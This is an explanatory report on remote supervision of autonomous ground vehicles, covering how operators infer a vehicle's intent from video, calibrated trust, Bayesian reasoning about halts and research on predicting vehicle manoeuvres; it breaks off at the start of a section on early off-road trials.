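# Appropriate trust in supervised autonomous vehicles: when remote operators can and cannot read a vehicle's intent

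## What is remote supervision of an autonomous vehicle, and what is appropriate trust?

An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) is a land vehicle with nobody aboard. A remote operator or its own software may drive it, or the two may take turns. Under supervised autonomy, the software drives while a remote operator monitors the vehicle over a data link and steps in when that seems necessary. Armies are testing this for supply runs, casualty evacuation and scouting, and robotaxi companies employ remote staff for comparable work on city streets. In each case, the operator has to judge from a distance what the vehicle is trying to do and whether it will succeed.

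Suppose an unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) is carrying water and radio batteries along a forest track to a small team in a clearing when it slows and halts. Its operator, eight kilometres away, has only the forward camera's picture, which shows a long puddle across both wheel ruts, a fallen branch over the left one, and trees on either side. Nothing in the picture moves. The operator can wait, redirect the vehicle or take control. Waiting is right if the software is planning a way round and the vehicle will set off again in ten seconds. If the software has run out of options, waiting leaves a loaded vehicle standing where somebody may find it. Taking control is also risky, because the operator cannot see what lies beside the wheels.

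The scene is invented, but something similar happened at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sent out four driverless vehicles to look for targets. According to OKdiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, the lead vehicle detected a possible target halfway up a hill and stopped to await orders, while operators followed all four vehicles from a room. For each detection, a person received an image cropped from the vehicle's sensor data. Those operators therefore had a clue to why the vehicle had stopped, whereas the operator on the forest track knows only that it has stopped.

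### Monitoring, assistance and driving

Engineers usually distinguish three kinds of remote operation, which differ in what the operator can do about a halted vehicle. The literature on them concerns vehicles on public roads, but the distinctions also apply to a UGV whose software has the same broad stages.

*Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (Bogdoll, Orf et al., 2021) defines remote monitoring as receiving data from the vehicle with no possibility of intervening. The data may be anything from a few diagnostic readings to full camera images. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann et al., 2022) allows the monitor slightly more control, such as triggering an emergency stop. Under the stricter definition, the forest-track operator would see the vehicle halt but could only call someone able to intervene.

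In remote assistance the vehicle goes on driving itself and the operator supplies something it lacks. The help is event-driven: it comes when the automation meets a situation it cannot manage, or when the operator notices that it needs information. Majstorović and colleagues describe several forms, and each would give the forest-track operator a different screen and a different power:

- With waypoint guidance, the operator clicks points on the camera image or a map. The vehicle fits a path to them and may depart from it somewhat to suit what its sensors detect.
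- With interactive path planning, the software computes several possible paths and overlays them on the picture, and the operator picks one.
- With perception modification, the operator sees the vehicle's list of detected objects and its map of free and occupied space, with video laid over them, and can draw a polygon around the branch and reclassify that patch of ground as free.

In remote driving, the operator controls the vehicle's motion directly, usually with a steering wheel and pedals and a view built from video and sometimes laser data. Communication delay and limited awareness of the surroundings are persistent problems. Some systems reduce them with shared control, in which the vehicle's controller can override a command that would cause a collision.

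Researchers draw the lines between kinds of remote operation differently. In trajectory guidance, the operator supplies a path and a speed profile, and the vehicle follows them. Majstorović and colleagues count this as remote driving, while *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a comparison of control concepts at road works, classes its own version as assistance. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) offers a test that settles most such cases. Driving software senses, plans and then acts. The operator is assisting if their input enters at the sensing or planning stage, and driving if it goes straight to the controllers or actuators. The type of control device does not matter. If an operator turns a steering wheel to indicate that an object is safe to drive over, and the software treats that as information, the operator is assisting. Shi and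 colleagues do not count monitoring as a separate form of remote operation, because a person can only monitor well with a defined objective, and that objective comes from the assisting or the driving.

Shi and colleagues also warn that if an assistant declares an area drivable after the software has refused to enter it, the vehicle may leave the conditions it was designed for. Its collision avoidance, which is part of what makes light supervision reasonable, is then no longer reliable. In that case, they hold, continuous monitoring becomes mandatory.

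A remote driver has little need to read the vehicle's intent, because the driver makes the plan. A remote assistant who approves one of three paths suggested by the software contributes far less, but depends far more on understanding what the software will do after the approval. As operators move from driving to supervision, they do less manual work, and reading the vehicle's intent becomes a larger part of the work that remains.

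### Where supervised ground vehicles work in 2026

*Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 100,000 front-line missions between the start of 2026 and 20 August. Very few of these were combat missions, and in Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade about 19 of every 20 tasks are logistics or evacuation. On one run near Pokrovsk in March, a robot travelled about 12 kilometres each way over 12 hours to fetch a single casualty. A drone hit the robot and it briefly lost communications, but the soldier survived.

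Most of these machines are still remotely operated or have only limited autonomy, according to an analysis by two retired US Army leaders, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, relayed in Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026). Ukraine is therefore good evidence that armies want UGVs, but weaker evidence about how well people supervise them. Rowland and Hester also explain why supervision is coming anyway: a brigade cannot field many vehicles if each one needs a soldier controlling it continuously.

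Trials of supervised autonomous vehicles are now frequent. During an exercise in November 2025, American cavalry soldiers sent vehicles on long-range reconnaissance. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) reports that the vehicles' off-road software needs neither GPS nor a pre-mapped route. The Fort Knox test used vehicles from the same DARPA programme. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that movement and detection in that test were autonomous, but a person had to approve any engagement. It also reports that further tests, with serving soldiers, are scheduled for December. In Honolulu, from 4 to 13 November 2026, soldiers tried out resupply and evacuation systems from six companies. MeriTalk's *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements* reports that some lacked mobility or carried their weight too high to stay stable.

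A ten-day European Defence Agency trial in snow-covered Norwegian terrain in February 2026 bears most directly on the forest track. *The European Defence Agency tested unmanned combat vehicles in Norway*, from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI), reports that interference disrupted communications in the run-up to the trial, although nobody was jamming them. Lieutenant Colonel Sven Bjerke of FFI considers the technology already good enough for transport on fixed roads and routes. Problems arise when a vehicle must find its own way through terrain fast enough to avoid being exposed for too long. In those conditions, a vehicle may halt for reasons its operator cannot guess, and the link between them may not carry a full picture.

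In a US Army Research Laboratory simulation, 13 soldiers ran a mixed formation of air and ground vehicles for two weeks, and the workload they reported stayed stable as missions grew more complex. According to Military Times, a separate study by the same laboratory listed soldier-robot trust and shared understanding among the areas that need more research. An operator can have a manageable workload without correctly understanding the vehicle.

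### Four levels of intent

A vehicle's intent is what its software is currently directing it to do. It has four parts, and an operator can get each one right or wrong separately. The goal is the outcome the vehicle is meant to achieve, such as delivering its load to the clearing. The manoeuvre is its next action, such as waiting, going round an obstacle or turning back. The path is the line it will follow over the ground, and its speed. The reason is the data or rules that led the software to choose that manoeuvre and path.

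The first three correspond roughly to parts of the planning software that Shi and colleagues describe. Global planning sets a route to the destination. A behaviour planner picks an action from a predefined set, a path planner turns the action into a collision-free line, and a trajectory planner adds the speeds. The reason has no module of its own, and may be an uncertain classification by the perception software or the way the planner weighs one risk against another. It may never reach the operator unless the designers make the software report it.

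Suppose the software on the forest track has marked the puddle as water of unknown depth and is preparing a detour. The operator looks at the picture and wrongly concludes that the vehicle is reacting to the branch.

| Level | What the software is doing | What the operator believes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Delivering the load to the clearing | The same |
| Manoeuvre | Going round an obstacle | The same |
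| Path | Off the track to the right, between the trees | Along the right-hand rut, past the branch |
| Reason | The water may be too deep | The branch blocks the way |

This operator would claim to know what the vehicle is doing and would be half right. The errors matter as soon as the operator acts. Marking the branch as harmless changes nothing, because the branch was not the problem. When the vehicle then turns towards the trees, the operator, who expected it to keep to the rut, thinks it is malfunctioning and takes over, interrupting a sensible plan. If the operator had predicted the path correctly but misread the reason, today's run would have gone smoothly. The mistake would surface later, at a puddle with no branch beside it, where the operator would expect the vehicle to drive straight through.

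### Trust and reliance

Most researchers in this field use a definition of trust that the human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See published in 2004. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". An operator who could see everything, or who had nothing to lose, would not need trust.

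Reliance is the behaviour that may follow from trust, such as letting the vehicle proceed or looking away to attend to another one. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, point out that nobody can observe trust directly, only its outcomes, which is one reason it is hard to measure. Trust and reliance can easily differ. Bidochko describes a Ukrainian soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Six ground robots sent to fetch him were lost, and the seventh brought him back. The people who sent the seventh relied on it completely, whatever they thought of its chances, because the alternative was to send a rescue team over the same ground. The reverse also happens, when an operator fully trusts a vehicle but takes over because orders require it.

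Appropriate, or calibrated, trust matches what the vehicle can do in the situation at hand. Overtrust exceeds that ability and undertrust falls short of it. According to *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams* (Ososky, Schuster and colleagues, 2013), a person with appropriate trust uses the robot for the parts of a task it does better or more safely, and keeps the parts it does poorly. The paper also notes, importantly for military vehicles, that the robot does some subtasks poorly but the human does them worse, so a low success rate does not by itself make reliance a mistake.

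They also separate trust in a robot's intention, the belief that it will act for the team's benefit, from trust in its ability to do the job. An operator can read a vehicle's intent correctly without knowing whether the vehicle is able to carry it out. For example, the operator may know that the vehicle is about to leave the track on the right and still be wrong to allow it, if the bank there is too steep for the load.

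### What the operator knows and what the interface shows

An operator has to know the situation to match trust to it. The standard account of this knowledge is situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The forest-track operator can perceive what is present reasonably well, at least on the strip of ground in front of the camera. But understanding what the halt means and projecting what will follow it both depend on the vehicle's intent as well as on the terrain.

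Observability is the degree to which the operator can tell the vehicle's state, intent and reasons from what the interface shows. It is a property of the vehicle, link and screen together, whereas situation awareness is a property of the operator. Low observability limits even an alert and experienced operator, who can only reason from the information received.

Assurances are easily confused with observability. Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, defines an assurance as any property or behaviour of an artificial agent that raises or lowers a user's trust. His example is a UGV trying to leave a road network while a pursuer chases it. The operator does not know in detail how the vehicle makes decisions, but can question it, make it more aggressive or more conservative, give it advice, and approve or reject its plan. A stated probability of escape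 would be an assurance, and a useful one if the number is accurate. Smooth driving and a green icon are also assurances, but either may raise trust without telling the operator anything about the plan, so an interface can provide many assurances and still offer little observability.

### Why the aim is matched trust

Walker and colleagues complain that some researchers still aim for maximum trust regardless of the technology. Trust also grows without any help from designers. They describe an on-road study in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance from the car ahead, on the same route ten times over two months. Trust rose steeply after the first session and levelled off after the fifth. Drivers tend to forget limitations of the system that they never encounter on the road. The drivers in this study were in the car with a full view of the road, but a remote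 operator could forget a vehicle's limitations in the same way after watching it cross shallow puddles every day for a month. Neither the operator nor the vehicle would have learned anything about a washed-out culvert in that time. For this reason, Walker and colleagues would measure experience by the range of situations a person has met, not by hours or kilometres.

Raising or lowering an operator's trust cannot solve the problem. For example, a vehicle might halt 100 times on forest tracks. In 90 of those halts it would recover on its own, and in the other 10 it would get stuck or damage itself. An operator who always waits prevents none of these 10 failures. One who always takes over prevents all 10, if the driving goes well, but also intervenes 90 times unnecessarily. A third operator knows the record and trusts the vehicle at exactly 90 per cent, which is perfect calibration on average.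 If all the halts look alike on the screen, that operator still cannot tell which 10 need help, and intervening in 10 halts at random would catch only one of them on average.

Only information that separates the 10 from the 90 reduces both kinds of error together. That information might be the reason for the halt, the planned path, or a wider view of the ground. The central question about remote supervision is therefore whether the operator sees enough information to justify the trust the task requires.

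## How does a person infer a vehicle's intent from video?

A camera feed shows movement, or the lack of it. The operator has to work backwards from that to a goal or plan that would explain it. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, treat this as planning in reverse. A planner starts from a goal and looks for actions that reach it cheaply, whereas an observer starts from the actions and asks which goal would have made them a sensible choice. In terms of probability, the observer applies Bayes' rule:

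P(goal | motion) ∝ P(motion | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability the observer gave the goal before seeing the motion. P(motion | goal) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing this motion if the vehicle has that goal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the two numbers for each candidate goal, then scales the results so they add up to 1. Each scaled result is a posterior, P(goal | motion), the probability of that goal given the motion. The rule works at any level of intent, so a manoeuvre or a reason can take the place of the goal.

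### How motion becomes evidence

To fill in the likelihood, the observer needs some theory of how vehicles move. The usual one is that they do not waste effort, so a motion is more probable the less it costs for a given goal. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, derive a formula for this, which in slightly simplified notation is:

P(ξ | G) ∝ exp(−[C(ξ) + V(Q, G) − V(S, G)])

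The symbols are:

- ξ is the path so far, from the start S to the present position Q.
- G is a candidate goal.
- C(ξ) is the cost of that path, in distance, energy or whatever else the observer expects the vehicle to save.
- V(Q, G) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to G, and V(S, G) is the lowest possible cost from S to G.
- exp(x) is the number e, about 2.72, raised to the power x.

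The term in square brackets measures the vehicle's detour. It is the lowest total cost of a trip to G given the vehicle's path so far, minus the lowest possible cost of the whole trip. With no detour, the whole expression equals 1, and each extra unit of cost divides it by about 2.7.

For example, suppose a UGV enters a field with two gates in the far hedge, each 10 units away, and the observer compares routes by distance alone. The UGV drives 3 units straight towards the right-hand gate, which leaves it 7 units from that gate and 9 from the other. The detour is 0 for the right-hand gate and 3 + 9 − 10 = 2 for the left-hand one, so the likelihoods are in the ratio 1 to 0.14. An observer who initially thought both gates equally likely should now give the right-hand gate a probability of 0.88. If the gates are closer together, so that the left-hand one is only 7.2 units away after the same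 drive, that probability is 0.55. The UGV takes the most direct route in both fields, but in the second its movement gives the observer almost no evidence of which gate it is heading for.

People's judgments follow this pattern closely, at least in simple settings. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze, seen from above, with three marked goals. Each animation paused partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the predictions of a model of this kind that allowed the dot to change its goal occasionally, and 0.82 with those of a version with one fixed goal. However, a much simpler rule, that the goal is whatever the dot has just moved towards, reached 0.96 and was sufficient in most of the trials.

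The difference appeared when the dot's latest moves fitted two goals equally well but its earlier path did not. In some mazes, a gap in the wall offered a short cut to goal B. When the dot went round the wall instead, viewers rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even while the dot's latest steps favoured neither, because they had noticed that a dot going to B would have used the gap.

This reasoning depends on having seen both the gap and the whole path, which the viewers could see on an overhead map with the dot's trail drawn on it. A remote operator who switches to a vehicle's camera after it has left the track has seen neither. The operator cannot infer anything from the vehicle's failure to take an easier route if that route was outside the frame.

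### Legible and predictable motion

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two easily confused properties. Motion is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and correctly from the motion. It is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect.

In the field with the closely spaced gates, driving straight at the right-hand gate is predictable but hardly legible. Anyone who knew the destination would expect that line, but for most of the crossing the vehicle could be heading for either gate. Swinging out to the right early on is more legible, because an observer can soon rule out the left-hand gate, but it is less predictable, because someone who knew the destination would wonder why the vehicle was not driving straight.

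Dragan and Srinivasa score legibility by averaging the probability that the observer gives the true goal over the course of the drive, with more weight on the early part:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) (T − t) dt ÷ ∫ (T − t) dt

G* is the true goal and T is the length of the drive. Suppose that an observer judges at three moments, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. If the straight drive produces probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, its score is 0.57. If the wide swing produces 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, its score is 0.86. (These probabilities are invented.)

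Legible motion has a smaller advantage with real observers. Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online, some of whom watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects close together. These viewers stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the target. On a score that rewarded early correct answers, legible reaches averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have scored about 2.5. The difference was statistically significant, but the type of reach explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in scores.

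Exaggeration also stops helping after a point. In a second experiment with 297 usable responses, the researchers bent the dot's path progressively further away from the wrong goal. Legibility rose at first and then levelled off. When they stopped the most exaggerated path halfway and questioned viewers, confidence had fallen and more people believed the dot was going to neither goal. Observers may take an extreme swerve for a malfunction because the goal no longer explains it.

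A military vehicle has a further reason to avoid legible motion because an enemy may also be watching. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that tries to reveal a robot's goal to friendly observers and hide it from hostile ones when each observer sees only part of the ground. The paper defines illegibility as 1 minus legibility, so the vehicle cannot inform a friend without also informing an enemy who sees the same stretch of path and reasons in the same way. However, the vehicle's software could send its plan to a remote operator over their data link without showing it in the driving.

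The operator of a supply vehicle usually knows its destination, having set it or received it with the mission. For the destination, then, legibility matters less than predictability, which is whether the vehicle moves as a vehicle going there should. Legibility matters for what the operator was not told, such as which side of a tree the vehicle will pass. Most research on legibility deals with where a robot is going. *Toward the Legibility of Multi-robot Systems* (Capelli, Santos and Sabattini, 2024) extended the idea to what a group of robots is doing together, such as gathering at a point or keeping a formation, and found that people could tell from the movement which of these the group was doing. Participants stood among the robots in virtual reality, because the study concerned people nearby and not remote operators.

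### A halt on the forest track

An operator can't use the cost formula to interpret a halt. The cost of the path so far, C(ξ), is the same for every goal, so it cancels out when the observer normalizes the probabilities. The remaining terms change only when the vehicle's position does, so the probabilities of the possible destinations stay the same however long the vehicle stands still. To learn from a halt, the operator has to compare explanations for it, using some idea of how long each kind of halt tends to last.

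Suppose the vehicle on the forest track has passed the puddle and stops again on a dry stretch, with tall grass between the ruts and no obstacle in view. The operator considers three explanations: the software may be replanning its route, it may have mistaken the grass for an obstacle, or the vehicle may have a fault. The numbers that follow are invented.

Based on past halts on similar ground, the operator gives these explanations prior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The vehicle stays halted for 12 seconds. Replanning rarely takes that long, so the chance of a 12-second halt is 0.1 if the software is replanning. It is 0.4 if the software has misread the grass and 0.8 if there is a fault. Multiplying each prior by the corresponding likelihood gives 0.06, 0.12 and 0.08, which add up to 0.26. Dividing each product by 0.26 gives the posteriors.

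The screen then shows the message "obstacle ahead". The operator repeats the calculation with the posteriors as the new priors, assuming that the chance of the message depends on why the vehicle stopped and not on how long it has been stopped.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of a 12-second halt | Probability after the halt | Chance of the message | Probability after the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
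| Replanning | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Grass taken for an obstacle | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Fault | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The halt alone moves replanning from the most probable explanation to the least. The most probable explanation is now at only 0.46, so an operator who acts on it will be wrong more often than right. The message "obstacle ahead" changes the probabilities far more than twelve seconds of watching does, because it is common under one explanation and rare under the others. If the interface displayed it at 90 per cent of halts, whatever their cause, the probabilities would stay at 0.23, 0.46 and 0.31.

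The calculation also covers only the explanations the operator considers. Baker and colleagues marked the possible goals on the maze, but an operator has to think of them. If the operator never considers that the vehicle might have lost its position fix, that explanation in effect has a prior of zero, so its posterior is zero whatever the likelihood.

### When two intents produce the same motion

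Dividing Bayes' rule for one intent, A, by the same rule for another, B, gives the odds between them:

P(A | motion) ÷ P(B | motion) = [P(motion | A) ÷ P(motion | B)] × [P(A) ÷ P(B)]

If both intents produce the same motion with the same probability, the likelihood ratio in square brackets equals 1, so watching the motion, however closely, does not change the odds. Experience can still improve the priors.

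Suppose that a vehicle awaiting an order looks the same on video as one that has lost its position fix, and stands still for the same lengths of time. If stops to await an order are three times as common, the odds that a stopped vehicle is awaiting an order are 3 to 1, and they are the same if it is still standing there ten minutes later.

Baker and colleagues' viewers rated the goals much as the equation predicts. While the dot followed what was essentially the shortest path to both A and B, they gave the two goals similar ratings. Once it had passed the end of the wall, one step towards A or B was enough for them to tell which goal it was heading for. A moving vehicle often resolves this kind of ambiguity given time, but a stationary one may not.

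Waiting helps when the explanations imply halts of different lengths. In the grass example, suppose the halt reaches 40 seconds with no message, and the chance of a halt that long is 0.01 if the vehicle is replanning, 0.3 if it has misread the grass and 0.8 if it has a fault. The probability of replanning falls to about 0.03, while misread grass stands at 0.51 and a fault at 0.45. The extra 28 seconds have made the harmless explanation unlikely, but the operator still faces nearly even odds between two problems that need different responses.

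When the video fits two intents equally well, the operator can also send a command and watch how the vehicle responds. An order to proceed should start a vehicle that was waiting for one, but probably will not start a vehicle that cannot determine its location. The response gives the operator new evidence, but this test may be risky during a mission.

Operators are similarly limited in judging whether the software is right. The vehicle may halt for just as long and send the same message for grass hiding a stump as for grass alone, so the operator still does not know whether it is safe to mark the ground as clear.

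### Borrowing from human drivers

The cost C in the formula is the one the observer expects the vehicle to minimize, which may differ from the one its planner is minimizing. Operators who do not know how the software weighs slope, soft ground or uncertainty have to make an assumption, and the most familiar model is a human driver. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of work on robot failures, describes how people tend to form beliefs about a system that fit their past experience, even without evidence for them.

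In Dragan and Srinivasa's study of the robot HERB, viewers did not find its straight reach any more predictable than the curved one, although the straight one scored better on the researchers' measure. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach, each gave a different answer. One thought the robot's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another thought the robot would be more careful than a person. The observers were reasoning sensibly from different ideas of what the robot could do.

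People also readily explain the behavior of driverless cars in the terms they use for human drivers. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to explain what vehicles did in short driving scenarios and 382 others to rate the explanations. Participants were as likely to mention the mental states of an autonomous vehicle as those of a human driver, and the raters scored explanations that gave a purpose higher than those about how things might have gone differently.

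In *Human Interpretation of Goal-Directed Autonomous Car Behavior*, Petrovych, Thellman and Ziemke (2018) showed 49 people captioned pictures of a car in traffic. One group saw the car with a driver, and the other saw it without one. The two groups' average ratings of what had caused the car's behaviour were similar in 55 of 58 comparisons. Inattention may explain part of that similarity, since only 17 of the 23 people in the driverless group said they had noticed the missing driver.

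Participants also disagreed more than the averages show. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, their ratings of whether the behaviour was intentional scored 0.96 for the human-driven car and 0.80 for the driverless one. When they rated whether something in the car's surroundings had caused the behaviour, agreement was 0.64 with a driver and −0.10 without, which amounts to no agreement. The operator has to make this same judgment about the grass, and Petrovych and colleagues' participants disagreed on it even with a caption describing what the car was doing.

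An operator can reasonably explain a vehicle's behavior by its purpose. "It stopped to avoid an obstacle" is a good account of the halt at the grass, provided the operator adds that there may be no obstacle. People easily forget to add this because a human driver would see that the grass bends, whereas a laser scanner may register only that something is in the way. The maze model also leaves out mistaken perception, since Baker and colleagues assumed that the dot knew everything about its surroundings. To recognize a misclassification, the operator has to keep in mind both the scene on the screen and the one the software has constructed.

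Robots' senses vary so much that an observer often cannot tell what a particular robot has detected. *Do You See what I See?*, which reports four experiments on whether people can track what a robot perceives, calls this the perceptual belief problem. An operator who reasons from human eyesight will underestimate the chance that a vehicle has misread grass, for example, and may then look for a fault that does not exist.

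### What a forward camera leaves out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who could see the whole moving figure. The maze viewers looked down on the dot, and HERB's arm was in full view. An operator with only a forward camera looks out from the vehicle and sees its movement as movement of the scene. When the vehicle turns right, the picture slides left, but only once the turn has begun. Someone beside the track might have seen the front wheels turn a second earlier.

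People can learn a lot about what a robot will do next by watching its body. Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026), in *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, filmed a four-legged robot from outside. Viewers correctly predicted its next action about 14 per cent of the time when it gave no signal, 44 per cent when it leaned or crouched, and 58 per cent when it used lights. The robot's own forward camera would normally miss these cues. A tracked UGV has no steered wheels to watch, and its lights and any lean of its body would also be outside the frame.

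Some intents that would look different from the side of the track therefore look the same in the forward view. The operator's inference depends on P(video | intent), the probability of seeing the video given each intent, and different intents can produce the same video. A vehicle holding its brakes while it replans sends back a still picture of the grass. A vehicle trying to drive on while its wheels spin in mud may send the same picture, if the spinning does not shake the camera. A bystander could tell them apart by looking at the wheels, but the operator needs a wheel-speed reading or a second camera.

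## How well can people predict a vehicle's next move from video?

In a direct test, operators would watch video from a UGV's cameras and say what the vehicle was about to do and why, and researchers would compare their answers with the plan in its software's log. No published experiment appears to have done this with an off-road vehicle. The nearest evidence comes from simulated cars, motorway footage, a walking robot and old army field trials, each of which covers only part of the task. On the whole, this evidence suggests that people recognize a manoeuvre soon after it begins but seldom predict it beforehand.

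Studies that show people onboard video usually ask them for ratings instead of predictions. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people monitor a simulated ground vehicle and a simulated drone, each through four camera feeds, while other vehicles approached. Participants rated their own situation awareness higher when a vibrating vest signalled where the danger was, even with the screens switched off. The vest may have been very informative, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings tend to reflect people's confidence more closely than their knowledge.

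People can also judge robots differently even when the robots behave the same way. In *Investigating Human Perceptions of Robot Capabilities in Remote Human-Robot Team Tasks*, Canning, Donahue and Scheutz asked 24 people to supervise two robots through their onboard cameras. The robots had the same abilities, but one was real and the other simulated, which nobody had told the participants. They performed equally well with both robots, but rated the real one's usefulness at 4.5 on a nine-point scale and the simulated one's at 3.4. Neither experiment shows whether the viewers knew what the vehicle would do next.

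### Predicting a lane change

Shen, Wijayaratne and colleagues (2021), in *AutoPreview*, came closer to a direct test. They showed ten people a three-minute video from the driver's position in a simulated self-driving car, with a rear view as well. Five of the viewers watched a car whose software could only follow its lane or change lanes, and which the researchers had set to change lanes aggressively. These five then watched eight new five-second clips and marked when they thought the software would change lanes. Their guesses were off by an average of 1.51 seconds.

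That is a poor result for such short clips. If the true moments had been spread evenly over the five seconds, always guessing the midpoint would have given an average error of only 1.25 seconds. Yet the viewers rated their confidence that they were within half a second of the true moment at about 0.8 out of 1.

The other five viewers watched a car under different control, with on-screen arrows showing when the software under study would have changed lanes. Their predictions were off by 1.00 second, and they were slightly less confident, at 0.7. The exact figures deserve little weight because each group had only five people. Still, watching the software drive for three minutes evidently made people feel they knew it without giving them much ability to predict when it would act.

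In *The PREVENTION Challenge*, Quintanar, Izquierdo and colleagues (2020) showed 72 people 30 clips each, filmed by a car's front camera on motorways around Madrid. A red box marked one of the other cars in each clip. Viewers pressed a key as soon as they noticed that this car was going to change lanes, then chose left or right. On average they pressed it 1.2 seconds after the manoeuvre had begun, counting from the car's first use of its indicator or first change of course, and about 1.7 seconds before the car straddled the line. That might have left a driver time to react, but the viewers were detecting a lane change already under way.

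Viewers who tried to answer earlier made more mistakes. The most common was reporting a lane change that never happened, which occurred in nearly two in ten clips where the car kept its lane. A slight drift within the lane was often enough to cause this mistake. These viewers had an advantage over a UGV's remote operator because they could see the indicators and front wheels of the car they were judging.

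### Predicting a robot's next action from outside

Cohen and colleagues asked 210 people to predict what a four-legged robot would do next. Each participant watched ten of 78 clips, each about ten seconds long, in which the robot turned, set off, passed a pedestrian or met one at a crossing. They chose from six answers: turn left, turn right, go straight ahead, let the pedestrian go first, stop or stay stopped, and "other". They also rated, from 1 to 7, how confident they were and how much they trusted the robot to move safely around people.

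| Robot's signal | Correct predictions | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 4.7 |
| Body movement, such as leaning or crouching | 44% | 4.2 |
| Lights | 58% | Not significantly different from no signal |
| Spoken phrase | 82% | Above 5.5 |
| Written phrase | 88% | Above 5.5 |

Viewers who saw no signal did no better than chance, which is about 17 per cent with six possible answers, yet their confidence was above the middle of the scale. Body movement tripled accuracy but slightly lowered confidence. Confidence rose clearly along with accuracy only when the robot used words. Even then, when two explicit signals such as text and speech agreed, confidence rose to 6.1 but accuracy did not improve.

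Trust ratings had little relation to how accurately people predicted the vehicle's next move. They averaged about 4.5 with no signal and a little over 5 with text or speech, and the differences were not statistically significant. An operator's trust rating would therefore be a poor substitute for asking the operator what the vehicle is about to do.

The 88 per cent score for words mostly measures whether people noticed and believed the text, because a display reading "TURNING LEFT" gives the viewer the answer. The researchers also filmed the robot from outside, so a remote operator watching through the robot's own camera would be closest to the viewers in the first row of the table. Even those viewers could see the robot's whole body and its position relative to the pedestrian.

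### How much of a scene people take in

To predict what a vehicle will do, an observer needs some grasp of its surroundings, and that takes time. *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, 2020) describes an experiment in which 34 people watched animated motorway traffic from the driver's position for 1 to 20 seconds, then rebuilt the scene by placing cars on a plan of the road. Their awareness of how many cars there were improved with longer clips and levelled off between 7 and 12 seconds. A later paper, *Take over!* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020), summarises the experiment as showing that people need about 7 seconds to grasp the number and positions of the cars, and up to 20 to grasp their relative speeds as well.

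Lu and colleagues then asked 32 people to imagine themselves in an automated car on a three-lane motorway. They added a hazard to some clips by having a car ahead brake to a standstill. After each clip, the viewers now chose whether to leave the automation in charge, swerve left, swerve right or only brake, and then rebuilt the scene.

With 3 to 9 seconds of video, people chose the right response about 95 per cent of the time when there was no hazard, but only 75 to 80 per cent of the time when there was one. They could easily see that something was wrong, because a stationary car filled the lane, but choosing a response was harder because it depended on what the cars on either side were doing. One second of video was too little in both cases. The hazard also drew people's eyes away from the rear-view mirror. At the end of the one-second clips, 10 per cent were looking in it when there was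 a hazard, compared with 48 per cent when there was none.

In their reconstructions, viewers misjudged the number of cars by 1.1 on average, out of five or six, and often put them in the wrong places. Some people decided well without being able to reproduce the scene. When a car on the left made swerving right the correct choice, 31 per cent of those who chose correctly then omitted that car from their reconstruction. They may have forgotten it, or had trouble turning a driver's view into an overhead layout. Across participants, decision accuracy correlated with accuracy in judging speed, but not in counting or placing cars, and relative speed takes viewers the longest to judge.

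These times are only a rough guide to remote supervision of a UGV. A forest track has fewer moving objects than a motorway, but its slopes and soft patches may be harder to judge than the position of a car. In a thesis on remote operators, Mutzenich (2022) expects them to have less situation awareness than someone in the vehicle. Lu and colleagues also didn't ask viewers what their own car intended to do, so the seven seconds cover only the surroundings. An operator has to work out the vehicle's intent as well.

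### Off-road trials in the early 2000s

Scholtz, Antonishek and Young began studying operators of a real autonomous off-road vehicle at NIST, the US standards institute, in *Evaluation of Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving* (2003). In *Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving* (2004), they compared field trials in arid and wooded terrain. They counted the interventions, analysed why and how operators made them, and timed how long operators took to gain enough situation awareness to act properly.

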